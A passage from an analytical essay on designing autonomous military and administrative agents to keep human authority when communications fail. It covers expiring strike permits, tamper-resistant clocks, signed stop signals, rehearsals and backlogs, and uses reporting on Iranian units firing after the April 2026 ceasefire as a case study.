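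*W* × *m* × e^(−*T*/*m*) + *K* × *T*

and it is lowest when

*T* = *m* × ln(*W* / *K*)

Take an average outage of six hours and a *W* of 100:

| Permit lifetime | Cost of jamming | Total if a captured unit does 10 of harm an hour | Total if it does 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 430 | 450 | 530 |
| 4 hours | 308 | 348 | 508 |
| 14 hours | 58 | 198 | 758 |
| 24 hours | 11 | 251 | 1,211 |

The best permit lifetime is about 14 hours for the less dangerous unit and about four for the more dangerous one. If outages lasted twice as long on average, both figures would double. If the harm from a captured unit were 100 or more an hour, the best lifetime would be zero, meaning the force shouldn't store permits.

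The formula doesn't account for an enemy who adapts to the permit length. An enemy who learns that permits last 14 hours will try to jam for 15, so the extra hours are worth having only if the enemy can't keep jamming that long.

Giving each action its own permit avoids much of the dilemma. The surveillance aircraft could carry a 24-hour permit to fly and watch, and a two-minute permit to strike. If an enemy captured it, the camera would still work, but the missiles would not once the strike permit expired.

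Permits that expire depend on a reliable clock, because a captor who can turn the clock back can make an expired permit valid again. Campbell proposes tamper-resistant counters that only go up, and treats any time earlier than the start of the mission as a sign of tampering. Under that rule, a clock that resets to 1970 when its battery fails counts as tampered with, and the machine loses all its authority. Campbell also suggests checking the time against satellite navigation when it is available. An enemy might fake those signals to push the clock forward, so the machine shouldn't accept a large jump from that source alone.

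### Standing orders and the Iranian ceasefire

A standing order tells a unit what to do if it hears nothing further. It works without a communications link and can keep a force fighting after its leaders are dead, which was the purpose of Eisenhower's advance instructions. But it can't reflect anything that happens after the commander gives it, such as a ceasefire or a family moving into the target building.

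Iranian forces seem to have fought partly on standing orders in 2026, after the war's opening airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 1 March, Al Jazeera asked the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on Gulf states, including Oman, which had been an intermediary in nuclear talks. He said that what happened in Oman "was not our choice" and that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given to them in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026).

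Araghchi had a diplomatic reason to blame isolated units. Two days later, a General Staff spokesman contradicted him by denying that Iran had attacked Oman at all, as Eghtesad Online's *Iran denies any attack on Omani soil* (2026) reported. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to Iran's neighbors and said the armed forces had acted on their own initiative after losing their commanders. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues that Iran's strikes on four Gulf states within hours point to a plan. That evidence is compatible with standing orders, which are plans made in advance, but it makes "own initiative" a doubtful description.

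Pezeshkian also announced that the forces should stop attacking neighboring countries unless those countries attacked first. The attacks continued, but this is poor evidence that the forces were following stale orders. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) reports that another member of the three-man leadership council said intense attacks would continue. The Revolutionary Guard, which controls the missiles, had answered only to Khamenei and appeared to be choosing its own targets.

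The ceasefire of 7 April is a better test because the order to stop reportedly came from the top. *Моджтаба Хаменеи объявил о прекращении огня*, from the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az, reported that Iranian state television read out an order from the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, for all units to cease fire about two hours after President Trump announced the deal. It also cited Iranian media reports that attacks would continue for a couple of hours because units in underground bases had no phone or internet connection. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) likewise reported Iran's warning that word would take time to reach its units.

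The Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026) says that after the ceasefire was announced, the United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones, and Qatar reported intercepting seven missiles and many drones. A drone reportedly struck a Saudi oil pipeline at about 1 p.m. the next day, too late to be explained by a delay of a couple of hours. The Soufan Center notes that the Guard has 31 separate commands, and considers it unclear whether they kept firing because communication was slow or because they disagreed with the ceasefire. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026) says it was also unclear when the deal was supposed to start, and that Iran reported new attacks on its own territory.

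The arrangement kept Iran fighting for more than a month after it lost its leader. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command network. In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026), he suggested missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers. Those may be enough to keep a war going, but an order to stop fighting would spread slowly. The isolation also makes disobedience easier, because a commander who dislikes a ceasefire can claim he never heard about it.

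An expiry date would limit how long a standing order can outlast the policy behind it, but it would also reveal to the enemy how long the force will go on fighting after its leaders are killed. A separate stop signal avoids this problem. Headquarters could broadcast a signed code by radio, which units could receive without replying and giving away their positions. Without the signature, an enemy could stop the force from fighting by faking a ceasefire message. A human crew without the code might still hear about a ceasefire on an ordinary radio and hold fire, but a drone needs the code unless its designers have given it some other way to detect a ceasefire.

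### Rehearsals

Fallbacks seem to decay without practice, as the Patriot operators' skill at tracking aircraft had by 2003. But practice isn't always essential. South Korea's disease agency successfully improvised its web forms after the fire because doctors and clerks already knew how to fill in a form, whereas few people can learn to identify aircraft during an attack.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets test requirements for military AI. Testers must combine the real system with simulations to safely explore how it fails and how well it works when degraded. They must also assess whether users can predict what it will do outside its expected limits, and support ways to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual's procedures don't specifically require a test with communications cut off. They also don't yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so they don't cover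 an agent built on a language model.

A rehearsal for either of the degraded modes above should cut the real link without warning the operators, because noticing the loss is part of their task. It also has to last longer than the permits. A four-hour exercise ends before a 24-hour permit expires, so it can't test what happens when thousands of permits expire together.

The return to normal needs practice too. Chan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which data to send first, in case the link fails again, and keeping accurate timestamps so that old reports don't overwrite new ones. For the payments office, the list of cancelled permits should probably come first.

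### Keeping a force in its degraded mode

An enemy who can't break a degraded mode may still benefit from keeping a force in it. On Campbell's default schedule, three days of jamming would reduce every isolated machine to a beacon. The surveillance aircraft could keep watching but couldn't attack anything new, and much of its video might reach headquarters only after it lands. If it always flew home by the same route, the enemy could also wait for it along that route.

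In an office, the damage continues after the attack ends. Suppose 10,000 payment requests arrive every day and the degraded mode can handle 4,000 of them. After 30 days, 180,000 are waiting. If the office can process 12,000 a day once the server is back, 10,000 of those will be new requests, which leaves 2,000 a day for the backlog. Clearing the backlog takes another 90 days, so a one-month attack causes four months of delays.

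A long stay in degraded mode also gives thieves time to learn which payments the agent still makes. They could look for regular payments to people who have died or moved away and try to take over those accounts. The ten-day limit forces a minister to consider this risk, but the minister may have little choice except to renew.

The defenders can get out without restoring the whole network. Chan and colleagues point out that commanders may be able to manage with less information, for instance by switching from voice to text. A single approval can be very short, but its digital signature may be long. On a 9,600-bit-per-second radio link, a common type of signature takes about a twentieth of a second to send. Many organizations are replacing it with longer signatures designed to resist future quantum computers. Based on the sizes Campbell gives, one of these takes about 2.8 seconds to send and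 another about 6.5. In the earlier example of a jammer that pauses for eight seconds, an operator who needed five seconds to decide would have just enough time to send the first but not the second.

A more compact design takes about 0.6 seconds, though Campbell warns that it is harder to run safely on small processors. Campbell's ground sensors reserve long signatures for important detections and mark routine reports with a 32-byte code, which both ends can check with a shared secret. A drone could accept approvals marked the same way, but each drone should have its own secret. Otherwise, an enemy who captured one drone and extracted its secret could forge approvals for every other drone that used the same one.
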